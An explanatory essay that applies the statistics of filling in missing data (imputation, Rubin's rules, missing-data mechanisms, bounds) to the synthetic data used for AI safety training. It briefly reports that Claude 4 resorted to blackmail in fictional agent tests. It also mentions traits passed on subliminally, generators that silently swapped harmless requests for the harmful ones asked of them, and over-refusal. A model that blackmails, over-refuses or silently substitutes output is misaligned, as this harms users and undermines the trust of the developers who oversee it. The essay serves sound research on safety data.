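# When synthetic safety data from a flawed generator can be trusted

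## Synthetic safety data and the statistics of filling in missing data

Synthetic safety data are AI-written examples that developers use to teach a model safe behaviour. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, first learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. That stage teaches them chemistry and programming, but also how blackmailers write. Developers then train them on examples of the conduct they want, and models now write many of those examples.

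The generator, which papers often call the teacher, is the model that writes the examples, and the learner, or student, is the model that trains on them. One model can be both. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) made two versions of each of its fine-tuning sets, one with answers from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one with answers from the learner itself.

The simplest kind of example is a refusal. For instance, a user asks which garden chemicals would kill a neighbour's dog without a vet noticing, and the model declines and asks whether the barking is the real problem.

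A critique comments on an answer so that a better one can follow. If a draft explains how to read a partner's private messages, the generator might write, "This helps one adult spy on another. Decline that part and talk about the suspicion." *REFLECTOR* (2026), for example, cut existing answers off at a random point and had OpenAI's GPT-5 explain what had gone wrong, then write a safe continuation.

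Agents are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line, and a trajectory is the full record of one task: the request, the agent's actions and the tools' outputs. For example, in one safe trajectory, a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent lists the folders, finds one called "payroll backup", and asks before deleting it. *RePolicy* (2026) uses a language model to make up entire trajectories, including the tools' outputs, as training data for models that monitor agents.

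Synthetic documents about good conduct look like ordinary articles or stories rather than chats with a user. One might be an invented local newspaper report about a hospital scheduling assistant that found its own mistake in the night rota and told the ward manager. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss how the model should behave, before any fine-tuning on demonstrations.

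Cost and scale are the obvious reasons to have a model write this data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's safety training, describes one set of about 10,000 transcripts and 30 million tokens (words and pieces of words), roughly the length of a couple of hundred novels. It also lists trying many variants of a dataset among the most important parts of the work. Paying people to write that much text, and to rewrite it for each variant, would be slow and expensive.

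Safety data can also be scarce or dangerous to collect. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the scarcity of specialised data as a reason for generating synthetic data, and lists safety among the uses. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), safety sets that start from broad, human-designed categories can miss unusual kinds of unsafe behaviour, so training mainly improves refusals in the cases those categories cover. *HazardArena* (2026), a test environment for robots, notes that having a person steer a robot through hazardous tasks is costly and may be unsafe. Its software instead generates a trajectory in which the robot starts the task, approaches the spot where the harmful step would occur, and returns to rest before taking that step.

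Outsiders often cannot examine the generator. For example, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that unreleased Anthropic models produced some of the synthetic data.

### How statisticians fill in missing values

In each of these cases, the developer lacks an observation and has a model supply it. Statisticians have long done something similar, called imputation, and have a theory of when it works.

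Suppose 1,000 people take a health survey and 200 skip the question about their weight. The 800 reported weights are the observed values, and the 200 unreported weights are the missing values. An analyst can drop those 200 people, but this discards their other answers and skews the result if heavier people skip the question more often. Or the analyst can impute the missing weights by fitting a model to the observed values that predicts weight from height, age and so on, then using it to fill each gap. Single imputation fills each gap once. The analysis software then treats the 200 guesses as measurements, so it understates the uncertainty in the result.

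Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin set out in 1987, fills each gap several times with random draws from the range of plausible values. The completed datasets agree where the observed answers settle the matter and differ where they do not. *Multiple imputation in a nutshell*, a section of Stef van Buuren's online textbook, takes the case of a disability survey. Someone who can walk can very probably get up from a chair, so a missing answer about chairs comes out as "yes" in nearly every copy. If all the survey records about a person is that she is a woman, her missing height will vary a good deal from copy to copy. The analyst runs the same analysis on every copy, averages the estimates, and computes the uncertainty by Rubin's rule:

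T = U + (1 + 1/m)B

Here m is the number of completed datasets. U is the average of their sampling variances, which arise from surveying only some people. B is the variance between the m estimates, which measures how much the estimate changes when only the filled-in values change. The additional B/m accounts for using m datasets instead of infinitely many. T is the total variance, and its square root is the standard error.

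Another section of the textbook, *Why and when multiple imputation works*, gives the example of a regression of body mass index on age with ten imputations. For the intercept, U is 3.408 and B is 1.454, so T = 3.408 + 1.1 × 1.454 = 5.01, and the standard error is about 2.24. An analyst who ignored B would report about 1.85. Missing data account for 32% of the total variance. When that share is above 50%, the imputation model influences the result more than the analyst's model does.

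Rubin's rule requires a procedure that draws new parameters for each copy before drawing the missing values. Murray (2018), in the review *Multiple Imputation*, points out that many reasonable-looking procedures instead fit one model, fix its parameters at their best estimates and draw from it repeatedly. The draws vary, but B is too small because it leaves out uncertainty about the parameters.

A language model used as a generator has one fixed set of parameters. *Safety Mid-Training* sampled its generators at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the word choice is), but a thousand such samples from one generator would still come from a single fitted model. If they agree, the generator is consistent, which is only weak evidence that it is right.

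B also doesn't reflect errors shared by every draw. If the imputation model puts each missing weight five kilos too low, the completed datasets still agree with each other, so the interval is narrow and wrong. Murray quotes a colleague who found that biased imputations made intervals fail badly more often than the variance formula did. Murray's own experience was partly the same.

In 1993 Rubin extended the idea to records that statistical offices cannot publish without exposing the people in them. He proposed that an office treat everyone outside its sample as missing, impute them all, draw samples from these invented populations and release those samples. *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) gives the variance rule for such wholly synthetic data, T = (1 + 1/m)B − U. Each released dataset is a fresh sample of invented people, so B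 includes ordinary sampling noise as well as uncertainty about the population, and subtracting U removes that noise.

*Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, 2026) distinguishes imputed data, produced by filling some gaps in real records, from synthetic data, produced by generating entirely new records. Most synthetic safety data consist of entirely new records, because the generator often invents both the situation and the response.

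### From surveys to safety training

The two fields line up as follows.

| Survey statistics | Safety training |
|---|---|
| A person who skipped the question | A situation for which the developer has no good response on record |
| The missing value | The unseen safe response that a careful person would have given |
| The observed values | Human demonstrations and labelled conversations |
| The imputer, who fills in the data | The generator |
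| The analyst, who draws conclusions from the completed data | The learner, together with its training procedure |
| The estimate | The trained model's behaviour |

Timoneda (2025), in *The Synthetic Imputation Approach*, uses this correspondence almost literally. The goal was to train a classifier to spot nostalgic sentences in party manifestos, but only 151 of 1,200 sentences were nostalgic. Timoneda kept 75 of the 151 and had GPT-4o write 76 replacements, showing it five real sentences each time. The classifier did about as well as with all 151 real ones. With only 50 real sentences, its scores were 2 to 4% too high, and Timoneda advises against using fewer because the generator then tends to produce near-copies. The method can therefore expand a small category but can't create a missing one, which is often what safety developers want.

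The correspondence fails in some places, including the purpose of the work. Statisticians want an estimate with an interval that reflects its uncertainty, while developers want a model that behaves as intended, and Rubin's rule does not apply directly to behaviour. A developer could have the generator write ten separate datasets, train a learner on each and measure how much their refusal rates vary. This would give a rough B, though it would still omit uncertainty about the generator's fixed parameters. Training large models costs too much for this to be appealing outside small experiments.

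The two fields also treat randomness differently. *Some dangers, some do's and some don'ts*, again from van Buuren's textbook, warns against using predictions as imputations, because best guesses vary less than the real data. A safety developer may want the best guess. If one careful person in twenty would have handled a dangerous request badly, a faithful imputer reproduces bad responses at that rate, and the developer doesn't want them in the training set.

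A more serious difference is that a prompted generator may not have been fitted to any of the learner's data, whereas an imputation model is trusted because it was fitted to the observed part of the same survey. The generator learned from its own maker's text collection and safety training, and it writes from instructions, which sometimes include a constitution (a written statement of how a model should behave). Drawing on outside sources can be an advantage. Meng (1994), in *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input*, stressed that an imputer may have information and judgement that the users of the data lack, and a generator may well know medicine or tax law that the learner's examples don't cover. ("Uncongenial" refers to a clash between the imputer's assumptions and the analyst's, which can also occur between generators and learners.) But the developer loses the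 basic safeguard of a model that at least matches the observed cases.

*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) provides some direct evidence on where such borrowed knowledge stops helping. On real-world datasets, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet filled in blanks in tables better than the standard statistical methods did, but they lost that advantage on artificial tables whose columns had no real-world meaning. The study attributes the difference to what the models had seen in pre-training. This suggests that generators will be weakest in the unfamiliar situations for which developers most need examples, though the evidence is limited because filling in numbers is very different from writing refusals.

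Synthetic safety data also differs from typical imputation problems in how much data is missing. Murray notes that when only a modest share of values is missing, imputations must be quite poor to overwhelm the observed data. If a model wrote every response in a safety dataset, there are no observed responses to dilute its errors.

### Four flaws in the generator and three kinds of trust

A generator's own training data can be flawed in at least four ways, and the flaws leave different traces.

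Some labels are wrong, as when a reviewer marks a veiled request for stalking advice as harmless. The generator then learns to answer such requests and writes examples that do so. A careful reader can catch these errors one at a time, but an automatic check may miss them. When Kutasov and colleagues selected examples with a preference model, which is meant to score answers by what people prefer, they got worse results than with a judge that checked only whether the assistant had given in to temptation. They suspect that the preference model, much like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in those scenarios.

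Safety data can omit some of the situations a model will meet. Nearly all of the harmlessness training Anthropic gave Claude 4 consisted of chat without tools, and the model then resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where it acted as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues now think this gap was largely responsible. Even if every chat example was flawless, only comparing the dataset with the situations the model would meet could have exposed the gap.

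The viewpoint of synthetic data can be slanted. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the model, lacking guidance, fell back on expectations from science fiction, where AIs often behave badly. The slant lies in the collection of stories as a whole, even if each story is unobjectionable. A generator can also pass on its own slant. Li and colleagues showed how much that could matter when two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which statement of values their synthetic documents had discussed. Turner and colleagues draw a similar lesson for official statistics, where whoever chooses the generating method also decides which version of reality the data contain.

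Finally, the generator may pass on traits that don't show in any of its examples, which researchers call subliminal learning. Reading or counting the examples won't reveal these traits, but a developer can at least check how the generator behaves before using it. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write one of their datasets because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct as an agent.

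"Trustworthy" can therefore mean that each example is right, that the set has the right mix, or that the model trained on it behaves well. People easily confuse these meanings, but a model trained on correct examples can still behave badly. In the 10,000-transcript set from Kutasov and colleagues, a judge had screened every transcript to make sure the assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the tests, so each example was right by that judge's standard. Training on the set lowered the rate of misconduct in the tests only from 22% to 15%.

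Even when every example is correct, the mix of examples can be bad. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), another project that trains models to monitor agents, rebalances its trajectories because otherwise a few frequent patterns would dominate and weaken the model's judgement on rare risks. Similarly, a dataset of flawless refusals with no harmless requests can teach over-refusal, in which a model turns away harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Measuring behaviour therefore requires separate rates for harmful and harmless requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both for Beam, which refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

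Statisticians call an imputation procedure sound only for a particular quantity and under a particular account of why the values are missing, as Murray emphasises. The same filled-in data can give a good estimate of the average and a bad estimate of the extremes. Generators should be judged the same way. If a generator writes dependable refusals of requests for poison, that isn't evidence that it can show how an agent should handle a payroll folder.

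## Finding what the safety data lack and whether the generator can supply it

Before asking a generator for examples, a developer has to find out which ones are missing. To do this, the developer lists the situations the learner will face, counts the trusted examples of each (those that careful people wrote or checked), and asks why some counts are low. Here is part of an invented list for an office agent that also answers questions in a chat window.

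| Situation | Trusted examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks in English how to poison a neighbour's dog | 4,000 | Such requests are common in chat logs and easy to judge |
| Someone asks the same thing in Portuguese | 60 | Only one reviewer reads Portuguese |
| Someone who claims to be a nurse asks about lethal doses | 35 | Reviewers skipped most of these answers as too hard to judge |
| The agent comes across a payroll folder while freeing disk space | 0 | Reviewers have only ever seen chats |

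In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) reviewed medical conversation datasets in this way. They found large collections of online consultations that lacked the labels a triage model needs, and carefully annotated sets of only tens to a few hundred visits, all in primary care. They found no datasets of paramedics' radio reports, emergency dispatch or nurses' shift handovers. Privacy and the cost of annotation explain much of these gaps.

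Safety data have similar gaps. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, describe IBM software that turns an organisation's rules for a chatbot into training data. They found a public safety dataset with fewer than ten child-safety examples, and had trouble finding any dataset on how a chatbot should discuss its owner's competitors.

A list like this contains only the situations somebody thought of. Logs of real use can add others, but a product that hasn't launched has no logs.

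### Why the examples are missing

The first piece of advice in van Buuren's *Some dangers, some do's and some don'ts* is to find out why the data are missing. The reasons determine what we can infer about the unlabelled cases from the labelled ones.

Rubin sorted the ways data can be missing into three classes in 1976. Here x is everything on record about a request and its answer, and y is the verdict (safe or unsafe) a careful reviewer would reach on the answer. R is 1 if the dataset contains that verdict and 0 if it doesn't.

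Verdicts are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of a label: P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1). *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, another section of van Buuren's textbook, gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. Similarly, if a disk failure wiped a random tenth of the reviewed conversations, the developer would have less data, but what remained would still be representative.

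Verdicts are missing at random if the chance that a case is labelled depends only on the recorded data x and not also on the verdict y, so that P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x). If the one Portuguese-speaking reviewer picks conversations at random, the labelled Portuguese cases can represent the unlabelled ones. Pooling the two languages would be misleading if the answers are worse in Portuguese, but the developer can correct this by weighting each language by its share of real requests.

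Verdicts are missing not at random if, even among cases with the same x, the chance that a case is labelled depends on the verdict itself. This may be true of the questions about lethal doses. If the answers reviewers skipped are unsafe more often than the ones they labelled, the labels make the model look safer than it is.

Nobody can tell from the dataset whether this has happened. Suppose reviewers saw 1,000 answers to such questions, labelled 720 safe and 80 unsafe, and skipped the other 200. If they skipped a fifth of the answers regardless of quality, about 90% of all the answers are safe. But if they skipped 10% of the safe answers and 60% of the unsafe ones, only 80% are safe. In that case there were 800 safe answers, of which they skipped 80, and 200 unsafe ones, of which they skipped 120. Both explanations predict the same counts, so no test on those counts can show which is right.

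Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved the general result. A model of incomplete data splits into three factors:

f(r) × f(y_obs | r) × f(y_mis | y_obs, r)

Here r is the pattern of gaps, y_obs the observed values and y_mis the missing ones. The data provide information only about how often each pattern occurs and what the observed values look like within it. The last factor, which describes the missing values, comes entirely from assumptions. An analyst can therefore take any model in which values are missing not at random and replace that factor with f(y_mis | y_obs), as missing at random would imply. The new model will fit the observed data exactly as well as the original but predict different missing values.

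Better records make it more plausible that labels are missing at random. The textbook section *MCAR, MAR, MNAR* advises giving the imputation model every variable that might help explain why values are missing. A developer could log how long reviewers spent on each answer and ask them for a reason when they skip one, then compare skipped answers with labelled answers of similar difficulty. But confirming whether the labels are missing at random requires obtaining some of them, for instance by having a senior reviewer judge a random 50 of the 200 skipped answers.

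### Support and overlap

The payroll folder has a different problem. Whether a case has a label depends only on whether the model was using tools. Tool use is recorded, so the verdicts are missing at random by Rubin's definition. But there are no labelled agent cases to stand in for the missing ones.

Imputation therefore needs a second condition, called overlap or positivity. Every situation x the learner will meet must have some chance of a trusted label, so that P(R = 1 | x) > 0. Equivalently, each x must lie in the support of the labelled data, which is the set of situations with positive probability under that data's distribution.

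Overlap can be thin, as with the 60 Portuguese examples, or absent. According to *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (Xu, 2026), adding synthetic cases near the rare ones can reduce error where data are thin, but does not solve a structural violation, where some combination cannot occur in the data.

Thin overlap also does damage that the usual quality checks miss. Xu studied synthetic tables meant for measuring the effect of a treatment, and showed that a model's expected prediction error, apart from unavoidable noise, splits into two parts:

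L = E[Δm²] + E[π(1 − π)Δτ²]

Δm is the model's error about the average outcome for cases of a given type, Δτ is its error about the difference the treatment makes, and π is the share of those cases that received the treatment. When half received it, the weight π(1 − π) is 0.25. When one in a hundred did, the weight is about 0.01, so training hardly penalises the model for getting the difference wrong. In one of Xu's simulations, tables written by a language model were good enough to train accurate predictors of real outcomes, but two standard estimators applied to those tables gave treatment effects of 0.475 and 0.510, compared with a true effect of 0.418.

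In safety data, the "treatment" might be proof that the person asking about lethal doses is a nurse. If only one in a hundred such requests includes that proof, a generator could match nearly all the labelled answers and still learn little about how the proof should change the answer.

### What a fluent answer beyond the data rests on

A generator asked for a payroll-folder example will write one that reads as smoothly as the refusals about dogs. It learned grammar and tone from all its training text, so its prose doesn't get worse on topics the safety examples don't cover.

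Ordinary statistical models have the same weakness. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, take a model in which an extra year of education raises annual income by $1,000. The same formula predicts that 50 extra years would raise it by $50,000. The model also produces a confidence interval, but that interval assumes the straight line continues. A curve that fits the observed data equally well might give an answer far outside it.

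King and Zeng proved that the room for such disagreement grows with distance from the data. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that give nearly the same prediction at a point x* in the middle of the data. Suppose that their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. Moving from x* to a new point x can change each prediction by at most its maximum slope times the distance, so

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x*|

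to a close approximation. This is a ceiling, so two models may still agree far from the data. But if they disagree, the data cannot show which is right, and looking for a better-fitting model is futile. The answer then depends on the form of the model: a straight line, a curve, or whatever a neural network's design and training happen to favour.

Sometimes a generator's extrapolations have the right form. In a test from *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model extended bell-shaped curves to much larger inputs than it had been shown. Its predictions correctly fell close to zero, but the same tendency would have produced large errors on a straight line.

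A generator's safety training may carry over to unfamiliar situations, and a written constitution can supply some of what the examples lack. But a fluent answer is not evidence that either has happened.

The slope condition also matters because safety judgements can change abruptly. "How do I read the messages on my phone?" and "How do I read the messages on my wife's phone?" differ by one word but call for different answers. King and Zeng's proof excludes such jumps unless the variables record what causes them. A generator that misses the detail that changes the answer can therefore go wrong very close to its labelled examples.

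### Is all prediction extrapolation?

Some researchers would reply that models always work beyond their data, and do so well. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction at a new point inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation as prediction at a point outside it. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

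In many dimensions, almost no new point falls inside the hull of the existing data. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a classic theorem shows that roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them are needed for their hull to capture a new point. With 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in the internal representations of a trained image network, which describe each picture with 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test pictures from ImageNet lay inside the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Since such networks are accurate anyway, they conclude that extrapolation in this sense is a poor guide to how well a model will do.

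Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusion. Bonnasse-Gahot found that small image classifiers kept their accuracy when their last hidden layer was compressed to four to eight dimensions. Most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. Closeness to training examples also tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, as one would expect of an interpolating model.

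Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats the dispute as a proxy for whether networks understand anything, and blames the confusion partly on a lack of shared terms. Much of the confusion is about the difference between a hull and a support. A new photograph of a cat may lie outside the hull of a million training photographs and still come from the same distribution, and so lie within its support. The test images in these experiments came from the same collections as the training images, so the good results give no reassurance about the payroll folder, a kind of case that could never have appeared in the labelled data.

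Prediction beyond the support is possible with the right assumptions. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that it can be stable for certain smooth functions of very many variables, but a key result requires a model built with advance knowledge of the function's structure. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026), Cen, Zhu and colleagues improved predictions on unfamiliar text by inserting synonyms at random into a text before the model predicted the next word. This method assumes that similar texts have similar continuations, which is false in cases like the wife's phone.

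### Putting bounds on what nobody has labelled

The economist Charles Manski proposed starting with no assumptions at all about the missing values and working out what the data still establish. Suppose 95% of requests are of a familiar kind, which the model answers rightly 98% of the time, and 5% are of a new kind with no trusted labels. Overall correctness is a weighted average:

P(right) = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × q

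The share of right answers on the new kind of request, q, is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall correctness is 93.1% if q = 0 and 98.1% if q = 1. The width of this range equals the share of unlabelled requests, so another million labels on familiar requests would not narrow it.

Even if the model's overall accuracy is at least 93%, it may be right every time or never on the new kind of request. The bounds on overall accuracy depend on the mix of requests. If the developer puts the same model into a product where 40% of requests are of the new kind, the bounds become 58.8% and 98.8%.

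Assumptions narrow the bounds, and stating them lets others object. If the developer assumes that the model does no better on the new kind than on the familiar kind, and at most 20 percentage points worse, then q lies between 0.78 and 0.98, and overall correctness between 97.0% and 98.0%. Assuming that the verdicts are missing at random, and that the two kinds do not differ in any way that matters, reduces the range to a single figure, 98%, but all of the extra precision comes from the assumption.

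A sensitivity analysis varies the assumption and shows how the conclusion changes. Let d be how many percentage points worse the model does on the new kind.

| Shortfall on the new kind (d) | Correct on the new kind | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 98% | 98.0% |
| 10 points | 88% | 97.5% |
| 20 points | 78% | 97.0% |
| 50 points | 48% | 95.5% |
| 98 points | 0% | 93.1% |

The developer then looks for the size of shortfall that would change the decision. The shortfall can be up to 20 points if the requirement is 97% overall, but only 8 if it is 90% on every kind of request. People who know the new setting can then argue about whether an 8-point shortfall is plausible, which is easier than arguing about whether the generator is "good enough". For training data, the developer can similarly write several versions of the missing examples under different assumptions and see whether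 small learners trained on them behave differently. For example, one version might show an agent that asks before every deletion, and another an agent that asks only before deleting files it did not create.

Molenberghs and colleagues describe a survey whose missing answers could later be checked against a vote. A month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence, the survey asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Staying at home counted as a "no" in the plebiscite, and many people answered "don't know". Counting every unknown as a "no" gave a lower bound of 69.4% for the "yes" share, and counting every unknown as a "yes" gave an upper bound of 90.4%. Nine models with different assumptions about the unknowns gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. In the plebiscite, 88.5% of eligible voters voted "yes".

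Assuming the answers were missing at random gave 89.2%, or 88.3% when a third question was also used, so the simple assumption did well. Dropping everyone with an incomplete answer gave 92.8%, which is above the highest possible value. Some of the people dropped had said "no" to one question and "don't know" to the other, which was already enough to count them as a "no". Checking estimates against the bounds is crude but can catch a bad method, though only the vote could show which of the plausible models was close.

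### Checking whether the generator is out of its depth

One way developers can check whether a generator has left its support is to sample the same answer many times, or from several generators, and flag conflicting answers. This catches some guesses, but agreement between samples from one generator is only weak evidence, and different generators may have learned the same mistake from similar text. Cen and colleagues measure uncertainty beyond the support by the largest disagreement among all models that match on the training data, and a handful of generators can reveal only part of that disagreement.

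Another check measures the distance from each new case to the labelled ones. King and Zeng average the differences across all variables, scaling each by its range, and calculate what share of the data lies nearby. In their data on political regimes, about a quarter of the records were close to the scenario of Hungary becoming a full democracy in 1989, and practically none were close to that of Saudi Arabia becoming one in 1996. For text, a developer can use an embedding model, which converts similar texts into nearby lists of numbers, to find the labelled requests closest to each new one.

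Embeddings mostly capture topic and wording, however, so the questions about one's own phone and one's wife's phone may end up close together. Two-dimensional maps of a dataset can also mislead. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a many-dimensional cube in two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the convex hull of the others, but the drawings made points look surrounded. A map with no visible holes is therefore weak evidence of good coverage.

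Experts can also test for a gap directly by writing a few dozen cases and judging the generator's answers. They may find gaps that nobody had listed. Baracaldo and colleagues, for example, asked a legal expert to write rules for a risk that he thought was missing from an approved set, and he wrote them with two of his colleagues. But experts write the cases that occur to them, which may be the ones the generator can handle, and a few dozen cases are a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, 50 right answers out of 50 would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. Testing the trained learner in new settings gives stronger evidence, but only after the data have been made.

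### When the generator refuses to write the examples

A generator may be able to describe a missing example and still not write it. Developers need harmful requests to teach a model to refuse them, but a safety-trained generator may refuse to write them. According to Baracaldo and colleagues, prompting a model for "unsafe" examples yields text that reflects the model's own safety training instead of the developer's rules. The open models they used could not easily produce malicious requests for some kinds of risk, and in those cases an earlier version of their software returned harmless requests without any warning.

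This makes the synthetic data missing not at random, because the chance that an example is absent depends on how harmful it is. Suppose a developer asks the generator for 500 mildly harmful requests and 500 severely harmful ones, and it writes 95% of the mild ones and 20% of the severe ones. The dataset then has 475 mild requests and 100 severe ones, so severe requests make up 17% of it instead of half. If harmless requests fill the gaps and the next stage pairs each of them with a refusal, the learner is trained to over-refuse.

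The newer IBM software lets the developer see which categories are short of harmful requests. It turns a written rule into a prompt for harmful requests, removes near-duplicates, and has a judge model discard any request that does not break the rule. If the generator keeps writing harmless requests, few pass this check. The software generates safe responses only after this step, and the judge screens those too. Baracaldo and colleagues responded to the shortage by putting more real examples in the prompt, which helps only if real examples exist. Apartsin and Aperstein make a similar point about rewriting existing text, which can vary only what the originals contain.

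*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) instructs its generator to write harmless contrasts, which are requests that look harmful but aren't, with real ambiguity in either the intent or the action. For example, a woman might ask how an ex-partner could be tracking her phone. She wants to protect herself, but a stalker could use the same answer. A generator that avoids such material may write only easy contrasts, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and provide no examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

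A generator that complies too readily with harmful requests leaves the opposite gap, a shortage of refusals. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a safety dataset, reports this problem with the older model Mistral-7B. A second model, Gemma-2-27B, wrote 5,200 refusals and redirections, with instructions to vary the approach. Splitting the work this way lets a developer use a permissive model for the requests and a careful one for the responses. With either kind of generator, the developer should record how many examples of each kind were asked for and how many usable ones were received, since the finished dataset doesn't show which examples the generator refused to write.

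## When a generator can write better examples than it was trained on

Suppose the reviewers who labelled a generator's training data marked every veiled request for stalking advice as harmless. The generator may still write good refusals of such requests, but only if it can draw on something other than those labels.

Information theory explains why. Let Y be the right answer, D the flawed data and S the generator's output. If everything the generator has learned about Y came from D, the three form a chain, Y → D → S, and the data-processing inequality applies:

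I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; D)

The mutual information I(Y; S) measures how much seeing S reduces uncertainty about Y. The generator can rephrase the data or write many variations, but its output cannot be better evidence about the right answer than the data were. If reviewers mark every veiled request as harmless, their labels are the same whether or not the requests are dangerous, so a generator with no other source of information would write the same examples in both cases.

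But the inequality limits information, not accuracy. If every yes-or-no label in a dataset is wrong, its accuracy is zero, but anyone who learns this can flip the labels to correct them. More often, the information is mixed with noise, and good processing can extract it.

A generator can also improve on its training examples when new information enters the training loop. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a loop "information-closed" if a model trains on its own samples and receives no other information relevant to the task. A checking program, a scoring guide, a test environment or a separate teacher model can supply new information. For safety data, it might come from a constitution, a tool that reports which files an agent actually deleted, or a person who corrects a draft. A second copy of the generator adds little. As *Large Language Models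 are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out, if one model family makes the proposals, sets the target and judges the results, rising scores may only mean that it has become more self-consistent.

The generator's general training is another source. Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, describe a developer who turns a few real examples into a prompt and samples responses from a generator. The output can contain more than the real examples did because the generator adds what it learned elsewhere. They prove that the gap between the learner's error on the real task and its error on the synthetic examples is at most

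C × [TV(real, generator) + TV(generator, synthetic)] + sampling error

C is the largest possible loss on one example. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The first distance is between the real task and the generator's ordinary output, and the second is between that output and the finished synthetic data. Generating more examples reduces only the sampling error. The bound is also pessimistic about prompts, because a good prompt increases the second distance by moving the data away from the generator's ordinary output and closer to the real task.

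### Independent and shared errors

Averaging is the simplest way to recover information from noise. Suppose three labellers judge whether a response is safe, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Now suppose all three make the same mistake on 10% of cases, perhaps because they follow the same faulty guideline. If each is still right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on 0.8/0.9 = 88.9% of the other cases. The majority is right on 96.6% of those, which is 86.9% of all cases. Adding labellers cannot raise this above 90%.

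| | Independent errors | Shared error on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 80% right | 80% right |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Majority of eleven | 98.8% | just under 90% |
| Three labellers, when all agree | 98.5% | 86.2% |
| Three labellers, when they split two to one | 80% | 88.9% |

The last two rows show that agreement can be misleading. A unanimous verdict is much safer than a split one when errors are independent, but slightly less safe when the error is shared, because all the cases covered by the faulty guideline end up among the unanimous ones.

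Comparing the labellers with each other does not reveal the shared error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two situations in which the truth differs but each labeller gives the same answers in both. The best way to weight the labellers also differs between the two situations. Even unlimited unlabelled data cannot distinguish them, but a few correct labels can.

Safety errors are often shared. Reviewers work from the same rulebook, and models learn from much of the same text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. They built on an older measure:

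k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the models' confidence. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The questions were multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, so errors in safety judgements could overlap more or less than this. Still, a developer who polls three leading models shouldn't assume their errors are independent.

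### Models that outperform their sources

A language model can implicitly take a kind of majority vote among the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as scoring higher on average than the best of the sources that produced the training data. The paper proves that plain imitation cannot achieve this when every source is equally likely to answer each question. A perfect imitator reproduces the mix of its sources' answers, so its score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best.

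Lowering the sampling temperature can make a generator comply with dangerous requests less often than its training examples do. Suppose 70% of the training responses to a dangerous request are refusals and 30% comply. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator complies 30% of the time. Near zero, it always gives the most common response, which is to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training three models on online games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The first two models reached ratings of around 1,500 when sampled at near-zero temperature. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players blunder in different ways and the vote cancels the blunders. The third model did not outperform its players. Zhang and colleagues suspect those players' moves were too alike, and they did find less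 variety in that dataset. They also stress that their result comes from removing errors and isn't evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts.

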